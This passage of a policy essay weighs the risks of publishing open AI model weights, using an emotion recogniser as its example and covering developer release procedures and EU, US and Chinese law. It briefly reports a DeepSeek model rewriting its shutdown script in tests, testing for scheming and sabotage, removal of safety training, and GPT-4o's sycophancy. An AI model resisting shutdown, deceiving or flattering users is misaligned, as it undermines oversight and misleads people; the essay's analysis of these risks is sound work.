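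Publishing a recogniser would therefore add much less defence than publishing a tool that finds software flaws. In Commey's main calculations, safeguarded open weights are best in 60.4% of combinations when broad participation adds a great deal to defence, and in 26.8% when it adds little. Emotion recognition seems closer to the second case. Default safeguards would also achieve less, since it's impossible to tell from a recording why someone wants it scored. The programmer whose phone app helps people to read faces is not a defender, but the app is one of the ordinary benefits of openness. For emotion recognition, those benefits are a better argument for release than defence is.

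The formula for what a release adds still applies, but the rates would be different. Anyone who can download a file already has a substitute for a recogniser as good as LAION's, so publishing another adds almost nothing for them. The invented rate of 0.1 for petty abusers is probably too low here as well, since a jealous partner can already use a hosted service. At a rate of 2, a release would add 0.14 for that person after a year instead of 0.90. Someone who can't use either the weights or a developer's service would gain nothing until someone else built a simple app.

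A much more accurate recogniser would be a better candidate for a defender-first window, provided that defenders could use the time. When OpenAI held back voice cloning, banks could stop accepting a voice as proof of identity. The most useful protection against the sales tool might be a ban on using callers' moods to sell to them, which lawmakers could write without the weights. If a ban took two years on average to pass and enforce, and an equally good recogniser took three months to appear elsewhere, lawmakers with a one-year window would have the same 11% chance as the defenders in Commey's example.

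## How do developers decide whether to publish weights?

Developers who explain their decisions usually compare a new model with the ones people can already download, and publish the weights if the new model seems to add little danger. They run most of the tests themselves, choose any outside testers, and make the final decision. In late 2026 the Chinese companies Moonshot and Tencent also removed material on hacking from their training data. DeepSeek posted conditions for publishing its strongest models, but the document disappeared from its website a day later. These procedures weren't designed for small emotion-recognition models, and such a model would probably pass all of them.

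### GPT-2

OpenAI carried out the first well-known staged release of a language model in 2019. Its model, GPT-2, continued any text a user gave it, and the largest version had 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam and abuse in bulk. It therefore published only a version with 124 million weights in February. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November.

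OpenAI and outside researchers used the nine months to study misuse. They found that readers thought the model's text fairly credible, that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda, and that a detection program recognised its text about 95% of the time. OpenAI reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused the versions already published.

That result is hard to interpret because the fear may have been exaggerated, the delay may have helped, or people may have misused the model without anyone noticing. The delay also lost its effect before it ended, because two computer scientists from Brown University published their own imitation of the full model in August. OpenAI had not said in advance which finding would make it keep the full model private, so outsiders could not tell whether the evidence had changed its mind.

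### gpt-oss

OpenAI published its next open-weight language model, gpt-oss, in August 2025, after delaying it in July for further safety tests. By then it was clear that people would retrain any model they could download. So besides testing the version it meant to publish, OpenAI trained a copy to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking, and measured what that copy could do.

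OpenAI compared the retrained copy of gpt-oss with o3 and with the best open-weight models of the time. The copy did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High", the level at which it requires strong safeguards. Compared with the open-weight models, OpenAI found that gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could already do in biology, without advancing much beyond those models. An internal safety group reviewed the results, and OpenAI published the weights.

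A rating of "High" would presumably have stopped the release, since a published model has no safeguards that its users cannot remove. This gives the decision a firmer basis than a comparison with rivals alone. Competitors can raise the standard of what is already available, but they cannot move OpenAI's own danger level. (OpenAI can, of course, because it wrote the rules.)

Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, three researchers at a European think tank, call the approach sensible on its face in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, but object that it relies on a changing standard and internal rules, with no outside oversight. They also report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safety training have since appeared. OpenAI had tested a copy that was probably more dangerous than most of these, so their appearance doesn't show that its decision was wrong. They would have been a serious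 problem for a developer that had tested only the model with its safety training intact.

The stronger complaint is that one company's careful assessment does little to protect the public if its competitors can release models with the same abilities without one. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests, though those models may have been just as safe.

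### Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published the weights of its first language model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was holding back the weights of a lighter version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing. The company had published both models' weights by 31 July, when it explained its reasoning in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

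The company's rule is to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. It sees several options between a private model and published weights, such as a hosted service with monitoring, fine-tuning on the company's own machines, and early access for selected defenders. A model that seems too dangerous today can move to a more open option later if defences improve or new tests are reassuring.

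Inkling went through three kinds of test before release. The company's staff tested its knowledge of weapons and hacking and its ability to apply that knowledge. They also sent it harmful requests in 17 languages as text, images and sound, each paired with a similar-looking harmless one, so that a model could not do well by refusing everything. In a separate study, they fine-tuned the models to see how dangerous someone else could make them.

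Four outside organisations also got early access. Scale AI tried to make Inkling break the company's rules for its behaviour. Handshake AI examined how it responded to vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide or with eating disorders. Far.ai tested the model's abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model detected that it was being tested.

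Thinking Machines compared Inkling with open-weight models that people could already download. Inkling performed much like them in the company's internal tests, and the company concluded that publishing it was unlikely to add material risk. But SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, one of the best of those models, refused none of its hacking or biology tasks, so a model could be "in line" with its rivals and still help almost anyone who asked. Thinking Machines accepts that matching existing models is not sufficient. It also considered whether Inkling would make a harmful ability easier to use, because it handles images and sound, is easy to customise, or runs on ordinary equipment. This matters because two models with the same test scores can reach very different numbers of people.

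Thinking Machines writes that each stage should widen access "only when the evidence supports it", so a developer whose tests are inconclusive should stay with the more restricted option. The AI Frontiers commentary, by contrast, wanted publication to be the default unless there is confident evidence of harm. Much depends on how "material" is defined, and the company that decides this also earns money from a service for customising open models.

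### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4

Moonshot and Tencent tried to make publishing weights safer by changing what their models learned. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. The company had removed hacking material from the training texts and from the exercises in which the model learns by trial and error, but kept ordinary programming.

Moonshot measured the effect of these precautions by comparing the model with a similar version trained without them. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while the other version scored 90.5%. The precautions therefore doubled the share of points the model missed, from 9.5% to 19%. That would matter in an attack in which many steps must succeed in a row, but much less if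 the attacker can try again.

K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which British and American testers had found to be the strongest open-weight model at offensive hacking. So the filtered model may have added to what people can do with downloadable models, though an unfiltered one would have added more. Moonshot's comparison measures how well the filter works. To measure the danger the release adds, the company would have to compare K3.1 Pro with the best hacking model already available to download.

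Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If "absolute" includes closed models, as it seems to, this limit would let Moonshot publish a model far ahead of every other open one, as long as some American company offered a better one as a hosted service. Most attackers can't use that hosted model freely, so the release would still increase the capability available to them.

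Tencent published Hy4 on 4 November. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that the company limited the security material in Hy4's training data to "defensive" content, filtering out texts on writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), on penetration testing and on reverse engineering. Tencent promised a more responsible approach to training and release, but the report contains no measurement like Moonshot's, so it is unclear how much the filter weakened Hy4's hacking ability.

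### Does the removal last, and what does it cost?

The best evidence that removing dangerous knowledge from a model can last comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove texts about biological threats. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this, and they did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. But they could still use the missing information if somebody supplied it with the question, for example through a search tool.

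This method is less promising for hacking. A dangerous fact about a virus appears in a limited number of texts, and a model that has never read them will have trouble working it out. Finding a flaw in a program mostly requires understanding programs, which honest customers also pay for. Moonshot kept general programming, and its filtered model still scored 81%. Thinking Machines is interested in removing abilities that depend on specialised knowledge but treats the method as an open research question. Petropoulos and colleagues note that researchers have criticised related techniques as too easy to get around or too damaging to useful abilities.

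There seems to be no public test of how well the hacking filters in K3.1 Pro or Hy4 survive retraining. The obvious way to find out would be a test like OpenAI's on gpt-oss. Someone with a copy of the model would fine-tune it on hacking tasks and measure how much time and money it took to close the 9.5-point gap. If a few days on rented machines were enough, the filter would stop casual users but not an organised group.

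The harm to legitimate users is also unmeasured, but Tencent's list suggests who is affected. Penetration testers break into a client's systems with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Analysts reverse engineer malicious programs, taking them apart to learn how they work. These are ordinary defensive jobs, but attackers can learn from the same texts that teach them. A model trained only on defensive material might also have been less useful to Hugging Face's staff when they analysed the intrusion into their network.

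Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations to inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Removing hacking data somewhat reduces that benefit. To check whether the filter is worthwhile, Moonshot could test the filtered and unfiltered versions of its model on defensive tasks, such as repairing flaws and explaining the records of an attack. The filter would be worthwhile if it lowered the model's score by 2 points on defence and 9.5 on attack, but equal losses on both would mean it had only made the model weaker.

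### DeepSeek's policy and its disappearance

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic" risks, meaning risks to society as a whole. The summary attracted attention because it described models that DeepSeek, one of the most popular suppliers of open weights, would not publish. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the summary opens with a commitment to open weights, and that most of the company's downloadable models have the permissive MIT licence.

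By the next day, the document was gone from DeepSeek's website. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), seems to be the only report of the removal. It described the document's contents from copies that readers had saved. As of 5 December, there was no report that DeepSeek had restored the document or explained its removal. The company may have wanted to correct a mistake or may have reacted to developers who read the policy as the end of its open models. Until DeepSeek says more, the policy is good evidence of what the company was planning but weak evidence of what it will do.

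The policy covers four areas of risk:

- **Cyberattacks:** the ability to mount attacks on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological risks:** making it easier to design, obtain or use such weapons.
- **Harmful manipulation:** using persuasion or deception to influence large populations, or to sway decision-makers whose choices have major effects.
- **Loss of control:** an AI system that drifts from its intended goals and escapes human control.

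DeepSeek would approve hosted access and published weights separately, so a model safe enough for its website could still be rejected for download. Every candidate for publication would have to be tested without the hosted version's filters. When the safety organisation Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model in November, the model tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down in 12% of cases with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off.

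### Three levels of risk

In each of the four areas, DeepSeek would assign the model one of three levels by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models that developers can pay to use.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek would require before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
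| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis of how close the model comes to a red line, safeguards, tests without external filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The committee's approval, and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

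TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) stresses that DeepSeek sets the level separately for each area and ignores overall rankings. This is sensible, because a model that is mediocre in most areas could still be the best available in a dangerous one. Under these rules, K3.1 Pro would probably have been L2 for hacking, if it did surpass the other open models but trailed the American ones.

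A red line is a degree of danger that DeepSeek will not accept. The company takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which defines each by where people use the model, who poses the threat, and what the model enables them to do. The safety margin is the distance between the red line and the risk that remains after all precautions. In a hypothetical example with the red line at 10, if the assessors think the remaining risk is between 4 and 7, the margin is at least 3. If they think it is between 4 and 12, there is no reliable margin, even though their middle estimate of 8 is below the line. A model at L3 can therefore fail either because it is clearly dangerous or because its assessors are too uncertain.

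According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek would in practice rely on expert judgement rather than numbers, and has not committed to publishing the full analysis of the margin. Two careful assessors could disagree about whether a margin exists, and outsiders would have no way to check which was right.

The journalist 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, lists what the assessors would record about each hazard. They would estimate its severity and likelihood, explain how uncertain they are and why, and separate the risk this model adds from the total risk added by all releases. Recording the total helps with a weakness of the three levels, which is that their baseline rises as stronger models are published. For example, if Moonshot published a strong hacking model, a slightly weaker one from DeepSeek would fall from L2 to L1 and no longer have to go to the committee.

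### Who would decide?

At DeepSeek, an ethics committee of at least seven people would have to approve the release of weights for any model at L2 or L3. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that its members come from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that it may invite outside experts. Safety testers would work independently of the people who manage the release.

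That separation is useful, because a tester whose bonus depends on a launch date has a reason to stop looking for problems. But the committee consists of DeepSeek staff, some of whom work in teams that want the product to ship. OpenAI's internal group had the same weakness. Inkling's four outside testers could report problems, but Thinking Machines made the decision. No outsider could have stopped the release in any of these cases.

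If the committee found the remaining risk unacceptable, DeepSeek would not publish the model in that form. It could pause the release, switch to a different version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Moonshot and Tencent did roughly the last of these in advance.

DeepSeek would also have to use each release's model card, a document that accompanies the download, to confirm the assessment, name the risks it covered, summarise the results and explain why the company decided to publish. Outsiders could at least compare those reasons with the model's later behaviour. DeepSeek also wants its licences and terms of use to cover the four kinds of harm, but the MIT licence it mostly uses contains no such limits.

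DeepSeek's tests may underestimate the risk of publishing weights. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that can deceive and one that also tends to. This distinction is reasonable for a hosted service, where the developer controls how the model behaves, but it offers little protection once the weights are public, because anyone can retrain a model that can deceive so that it does. Testing without external filters does not reveal what such retraining could achieve. OpenAI and Thinking Machines retrained copies of their own models to find out, and DeepSeek's committee could ask for the same.

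### An emotion recogniser under these rules

DeepSeek's open-source risk policy would probably not apply if the company wanted to publish a voice recogniser like LAION's, which runs on a laptop and produces 40 scores. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) describes the policy's subject as systemic risk from "high-impact" dual-use abilities, and the policy mainly covers advanced general-purpose models.

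If DeepSeek assessed it anyway, three of the four areas would take no time, since the recogniser cannot hack, design a weapon or escape anyone's control. The fourth, harmful manipulation, looks more relevant, but standard tests would have nothing to measure because the recogniser sends no messages and so cannot persuade or deceive anyone on its own. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped write the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines, include persuasion and manipulation in their risk tests, but they test language models (latest version: Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The recogniser would count as weaker at manipulation than the strongest open-weight model, which would put it at L1, and DeepSeek could publish it after the ordinary assessment.

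The model would stay at L1 even if it became far more accurate at reading people than any closed rival, because the levels compare models by how well they manipulate people, and nobody would be measuring its accuracy.

An assessor could also consider what people might build with the recogniser. The definition of manipulation would then matter a great deal, because it depends on how many people the manipulator reaches and how powerful they are.

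| Use of the recogniser | People exposed | Would it fit DeepSeek's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| A negotiator scores the voice of a finance minister | One very powerful person | Yes, if the scores help |
| A sales firm scores a million calls | A large population | Possibly |
| A fake bank helpline scores 10,000 callers | A small town's worth of people | Probably not |
| Someone scores a partner's phone calls | One or two people | No |

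The definition also misses harm that many small users cause together. If 1,000 firms each used the recogniser to put pressure on 10,000 callers, they would affect ten million people in total, though no single firm would reach a large population. An assessor who considered only what the most ambitious user could do would overlook this harm.

Thinking Machines' approach covers more kinds of harm. Its outside testers looked at general misuse and at vulnerable users, so harm to a single person counts. However, those tests mostly involve sending a model requests and judging its answers, so they would reveal little about a recogniser, which processes every recording in the same way. The company would have to rely on its broader question of whether publication adds material risk beyond what people can already download.

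Today the answer would be no, because LAION's models are available and a similar one would add little. In June 2025, before LAION published them, the question would have been harder to answer. Free programs such as DeepFace could already sort faces into a few basic emotions, but a model that scored voices for doubt, distress and 38 other states was new. Thinking Machines would also have asked whether the model made a harmful ability easier to use, and might have treated the weights differently from a finished phone app that scores a partner's calls with one tap.

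Read strictly, the company's rule might have kept such a model behind a hosted service for a while, because nobody had measured whether mood scores help a manipulator, and a lack of evidence does not support the most open option. But that period would have been useful only if somebody had used it to measure this.

The other developers' procedures would not have caught the recogniser either. Moonshot and Tencent filtered material about hacking. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangers it tracks most closely and chose to deal with it through rules for its products, which have no effect on a downloaded model. It retrained a copy of gpt-oss for biology and hacking only.

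### A gap or a sound priority?

Developers have good reasons to focus these procedures on very large harms. A committee of seven cannot examine every small model closely, and it should concentrate on those that could help to start an epidemic or shut down a power grid. Extensive testing requirements would also be hardest on the developers whom open release is supposed to help. A start-up might not be able to afford four outside testing organisations, and a volunteer group such as LAION certainly couldn't pay for them to test each new version. If every specialised model had to meet Inkling's standard, only large laboratories could publish them.

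The harm from one more recogniser is also probably modest, since similar ones are already available. A developer like DeepSeek would be wrong to give a recogniser as much attention as a model that finds flaws in every major operating system.

But a low priority is different from an assessment that finds little risk. DeepSeek's L1 would mean that the recogniser is no better at mass persuasion than existing models, which is true but barely covers the risk from a partner who records phone calls. A reader who saw "harmful manipulation" ticked off on a model card could easily conclude that somebody had considered such cases. No other procedure would catch them, because LAION published its models without a misuse assessment and the conference that accepted its paper did not require one.

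So the narrow definition makes sense for DeepSeek's strictest checks, but it leaves a gap in the system as a whole. A much lighter check, taking a day or two, would fill most of that gap. Before publishing a specialised model, a developer could write a page or two on who might use it against other people, what those users can already do without it, and whether leaving out a component or a few of the scores would prevent the worst uses. This would rarely stop a release, but it might have led LAION to think harder about publishing a score for doubt than about publishing one for amusement.

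Large developers could deal with the large-scale part of the danger themselves. When DeepSeek tests whether a new language model can manipulate people, it could connect the model to a free emotion recogniser and run the same test with and without the recogniser's scores. If the two together were clearly more persuasive than the language model alone, the danger would fall within DeepSeek's own definition. The company would then have a reason to count that danger against the language model, whose weights it could still withhold.

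## What does the law say about emotion recognition and open models?

Lawmakers can restrict either the use of a model or its publication. The European Union has mostly restricted use. Its AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, and requires companies that use it elsewhere to tell people they are doing so. From December 2027, developers who supply emotion recognition systems will have duties too, even if they give the software away. American and Chinese officials have considered limits on open-weight models, mainly because of hacking, national security and trade. Neither country seems to have a rule that would stop a developer from publishing a recogniser like LAION's.

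### What counts as emotion recognition

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers systems that identify or infer "emotions or intentions of natural persons on the basis of their biometric data", in the wording of the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. Biometric data here means personal data that software extracts from someone's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice, walk or typing rhythm. EU data protection law counts such data as biometric only if it can identify the person, but the AI Act does not require this.

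The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret this definition. A program that detects a smile does not recognise emotion, but one that infers that the person is happy does. The Commission reads "emotion" broadly, with examples that include boredom and interest, so doubt would presumably count as well. Pain and fatigue are physical states and do not count, so a few of LAION's 40 scores fall outside the definition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

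Inferring someone's mood from written text alone also falls outside the rules on emotion recognition, because the words are not biometric data. The rules cover a program that infers a customer's anger from the rhythm of their typing, but not one that infers it from the wording of their complaint. This leaves a large gap, because a company could transcribe its recorded calls and score the transcripts instead, perhaps with little loss of accuracy. Data protection law would still apply to the transcripts.

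### The ban at work and in education

The ban and the Act's other prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. Lawmakers said they imposed the ban because they doubted that emotion recognition was reliable and thought that employees and students were in a weak position to refuse it.

The European Commission interprets "workplace" to include job applicants, contractors, volunteers and people who work online. A call centre may not track its employees' anger through their voices or webcams. A university may use eye tracking to catch cheating in an online exam, as long as the software does not also infer anxiety. A language-learning app may read the emotions of people who choose it themselves, but a school may not require its pupils to use it. The assistants LAION hopes for, which would notice when a pupil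 is confused, could therefore be used at home but probably not in a European classroom.

The Act makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but the Commission interprets them narrowly. An employer could use emotion recognition to help an autistic employee understand colleagues, or to detect dangerous stress in someone who handles hazardous chemicals. The employer could not use it to monitor stress in general, look for burnout or prevent theft. The Commission would also allow emotion recognition in staff training if the results never reach the personnel department or affect anyone's job.

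A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Selling to people according to their mood

The ban does not protect customers. The European Commission even uses a call centre that tracks its customers' anger or impatience as an example of something the workplace ban allows. Such a company could still break the Act's separate ban on harmful manipulation, which applies only when all of these conditions hold:

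- Someone supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or have that effect, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Another ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely.

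The imagined sales tool closely resembles one of the Commission's examples of manipulation, in which a company secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. If the company instead analysed customers' emotions with their knowledge, to give them better support, the Commission would call it persuasion.

Manipulation in this sense is not automatically illegal, because of the harm condition. A caller who loses their savings has clearly suffered significant harm, but one who overpays by €20 probably has not. Most people the tool pressured would have to rely on consumer law, which bans misleading and aggressive selling without requiring significant harm.

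The ban can apply even if nobody meant to manipulate anyone. The Commission mentions systems that learn manipulative techniques because their training rewards human approval, which is roughly how GPT-4o became sycophantic. A developer who took suitable precautions would not be liable for incidental lapses. The Commission also accepts companion apps that use emotional technology to be more engaging, unless they are likely to cause serious harm such as unhealthy dependence. A farewell message that keeps someone chatting for another minute would probably be legal under this ban.

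### Duties for permitted systems

Companies that lawfully use emotion recognition must inform the people exposed to it. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, this notice must be clear and visible, but the Act does not prescribe its form. A call centre might announce at the start of a call that software will analyse the caller's voice for emotion.

The Act also classes every permitted emotion recognition system as high-risk. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system and supplies it under their own name, will have to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and make human oversight possible. For biometric systems, the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also requires an outside assessor if no official technical standards exist or the provider has not fully applied them.

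The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the law to postpone the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. It did not change the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace. Most of the duties to inform people also kept their original date, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

| Rule | Applies from |
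|---|---|
| Bans on emotion recognition at work and in education, and on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 (the Commission can impose fines from August 2026) |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
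| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* discusses a grace period for systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin. Providers of these systems have to comply only if they later change the design significantly. An emotion recogniser that a developer publishes in 2026 and leaves unchanged could therefore escape most of these duties.

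### Where the open-source exemption stops

The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but not if they are high-risk, fall under one of the bans, or trigger the duty to inform people. A finished emotion recognition system always meets at least one of these conditions, so an open licence does not exempt its developer.

This affects welcome uses too. The European Commission gives the example of an autistic person who uses emotion recognition privately. The user has no duties under the Act, but the provider must meet every high-risk requirement. The programmer whose phone app helps people read faces would therefore need the same documentation, and perhaps the same outside assessment, as the company behind the sales tool. The 2026 amendments help a little by letting small companies use a simplified form.

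A developer who publishes only weights may have fewer duties. According to a recital of the Act, a model becomes a system once someone adds parts such as a user interface. A bare file of weights is arguably a component, but a download that includes a ready-to-run program looks more like a system. The Act also covers only systems that someone supplies in the course of a commercial activity, or puts into service. A company cannot avoid the Act by charging nothing, but a volunteer group with nothing to sell might not be covered.

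The law also exempts models and systems whose only purpose is research. LAION's licence permits commercial use, which weakens any claim to this exemption.

### Lighter duties for open general-purpose models

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks. A recogniser that only produces 40 emotion scores is not a general-purpose model. According to Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), developers of open general-purpose models are exempt from only two duties, which are drawing up technical documentation and giving information to companies that build the model into their products. The developers must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data.

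To qualify for the exemption, developers must release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it, and must publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. An awkward side effect is that a developer who adds a clause against manipulation to an otherwise free licence may lose the exemption.

The exemption does not apply to models that present a systemic risk. The Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce large-scale risks whether or not they publish the weights. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice encourages open developers to focus on adding safeguards before release and warning later users.

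### A call centre downloads an emotion model

Suppose a developer in Berlin publishes a voice emotion recogniser under a permissive licence, with a small program that runs it. A call centre in Lyon downloads it and uses it to score the emotions of its staff and customers.

| What happens | Relevant rule | Who breaks it? |
|---|---|---|
| The centre scores its staff for anger and shows managers the results | Workplace ban | The call centre |
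| It warns staff when a caller is angry, and tells callers about the software | High-risk duties, from December 2027 | Nobody, if it meets them |
| It scores callers without telling them | Duty to inform | The call centre |
| It secretly looks for frightened callers and sells them ruinous loans | Ban on harmful manipulation, duty to inform | The call centre |
| The developer publishes the recogniser without a stated workplace use | High-risk duties, from December 2027 | Nobody yet |
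| The developer advertises it for monitoring staff | Workplace ban | The developer, and any employer who uses it this way |

The European Commission says that an employer who infers its staff's emotions breaks the ban whether or not the supplier's terms forbade it, so the licence does not affect the call centre's guilt. Because a recorded call contains both the customer's and the employee's voices, the centre should separate out the employee's voice and discard it to score customers legally. The Commission tolerates some accidental scoring of staff if the system is aimed at other people and the scoring is unavoidable.

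If the centre builds its own system from the weights, it becomes a provider as well as a user, and will have the high-risk duties of both from December 2027. The original developer might then have to give the centre documentation. But under the European Union's amendments, a developer can avoid this by clearly stating that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A warning on a download page may therefore affect the developer's duties even if the licence does not require users to follow it.

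A regulator can act against the call centre because it is an identifiable business. Anyone affected can complain to the national authority, but employees and callers may never learn that software scored them. If the centre had rented a hosted emotion recogniser, the Commission would expect the provider to act once it discovered the misuse, but the developer of a downloaded model has no way to discover it.

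The other two abusers are much harder to reach. The Act applies to a fake bank helpline abroad if it uses the scores on people in the EU, but a gang that already ignores the law against fraud will not bother to notify callers. Someone who scores a partner's calls at home might claim the exemption for private use. The Commission says this exemption does not cover criminal activity, so it would not apply where secret recording is a crime. Even then, the criminal law would probably matter more than the AI Act.

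### What American officials considered

American lawmakers have come closest to regulating weights through export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of the most powerful models. The rule exempted open-weight models, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. US export law does not control technology that anyone can obtain and pass on freely. *The open weight paradox* argues that exemptions like this made the rule largely symbolic. President Trump scrapped the rule later that year.

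According to Lawfare, the June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first time the United States applied export controls to an AI model instead of chips. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone in the world to download.

Officials had been discussing Chinese open models since 2025, and Kimi K3's release in July 2026 revived several proposals. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describe four:

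- The Commerce Department could put Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence.
- It could restrict Chinese models under rules that protect supply chains.
- Security agencies could publish a warning to discourage companies from using them.
- An executive order could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

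These would restrict or discourage the use of Chinese models in the United States, but none would stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. They would work best on large hosting companies and their customers. A hosting rule could affect the provider that runs Airbnb's customised Qwen, for example, but not a programmer with a copy on a laptop. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* suggests that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible.

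The White House then took a softer line in public. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in late July it supported open-weight models in general while accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model. Senior officials had debated sanctions and trade bans but backed off for the time being after protests from the industry, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarising New York Times reporting. In October the government ordered federal agencies to ban DeepSeek, according to ChinaTechNews. The order does not apply to private companies.

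There still seems to be no federal rule on who may publish weights. The government's framework for advanced models provides for cooperation before release. An expert quoted by Axios stressed that the framework was separate from the dispute over Chinese models. A licensing rule might face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections.

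### Where export controls can work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints, which are stages that a few identifiable companies control. Making the machines that produce advanced chips is one example. An August 2026 article in Just Security likewise argues that controls on these machines still impose real costs and delays, but that export controls are unlikely to succeed against open models that developers around the world already share and adapt.

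Few people have access to a model's weights before a company publishes them, so a government could act then, but not after publication.

For emotion recognition, even controls at the earlier stages do little. A developer can train a small recogniser without many advanced chips, and a fraud ring can run it on a laptop. Chip controls that slowed the next frontier model by a year might not delay a better recogniser at all.

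### What China has proposed

In October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own, which were open for public comment late that month. According to ChinaTechNews, the draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malicious software, and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. The stated reason is the danger to critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems. It is unclear whether publishing a general-purpose model that happens to be good at finding flaws would count as exporting such a tool. If it did, the rule could affect models like Kimi K3.1 Pro.

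In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that the Chinese government could have stopped its companies from publishing weights but had not, and infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. In July, President Xi Jinping called for openness but also security and control, and Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance them. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown, since the state already monitors online communication closely, but thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could plausibly trigger one. Mark Witzke, a researcher quoted in *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026), also thinks China may come to see the most capable models as too dangerous to release openly.

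In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed that AI companion services should assess their users' emotions and dependence, and intervene when they found extreme distress or signs of addiction. The draft treated some monitoring of users' emotions as a safety measure, whereas an EU company has to justify and disclose emotion recognition. The Chinese rule might have caught an app that kept lonely users from leaving, but it would also have given the app's owner a reason to collect information useful for manipulation.

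### Should the law regulate use or release?

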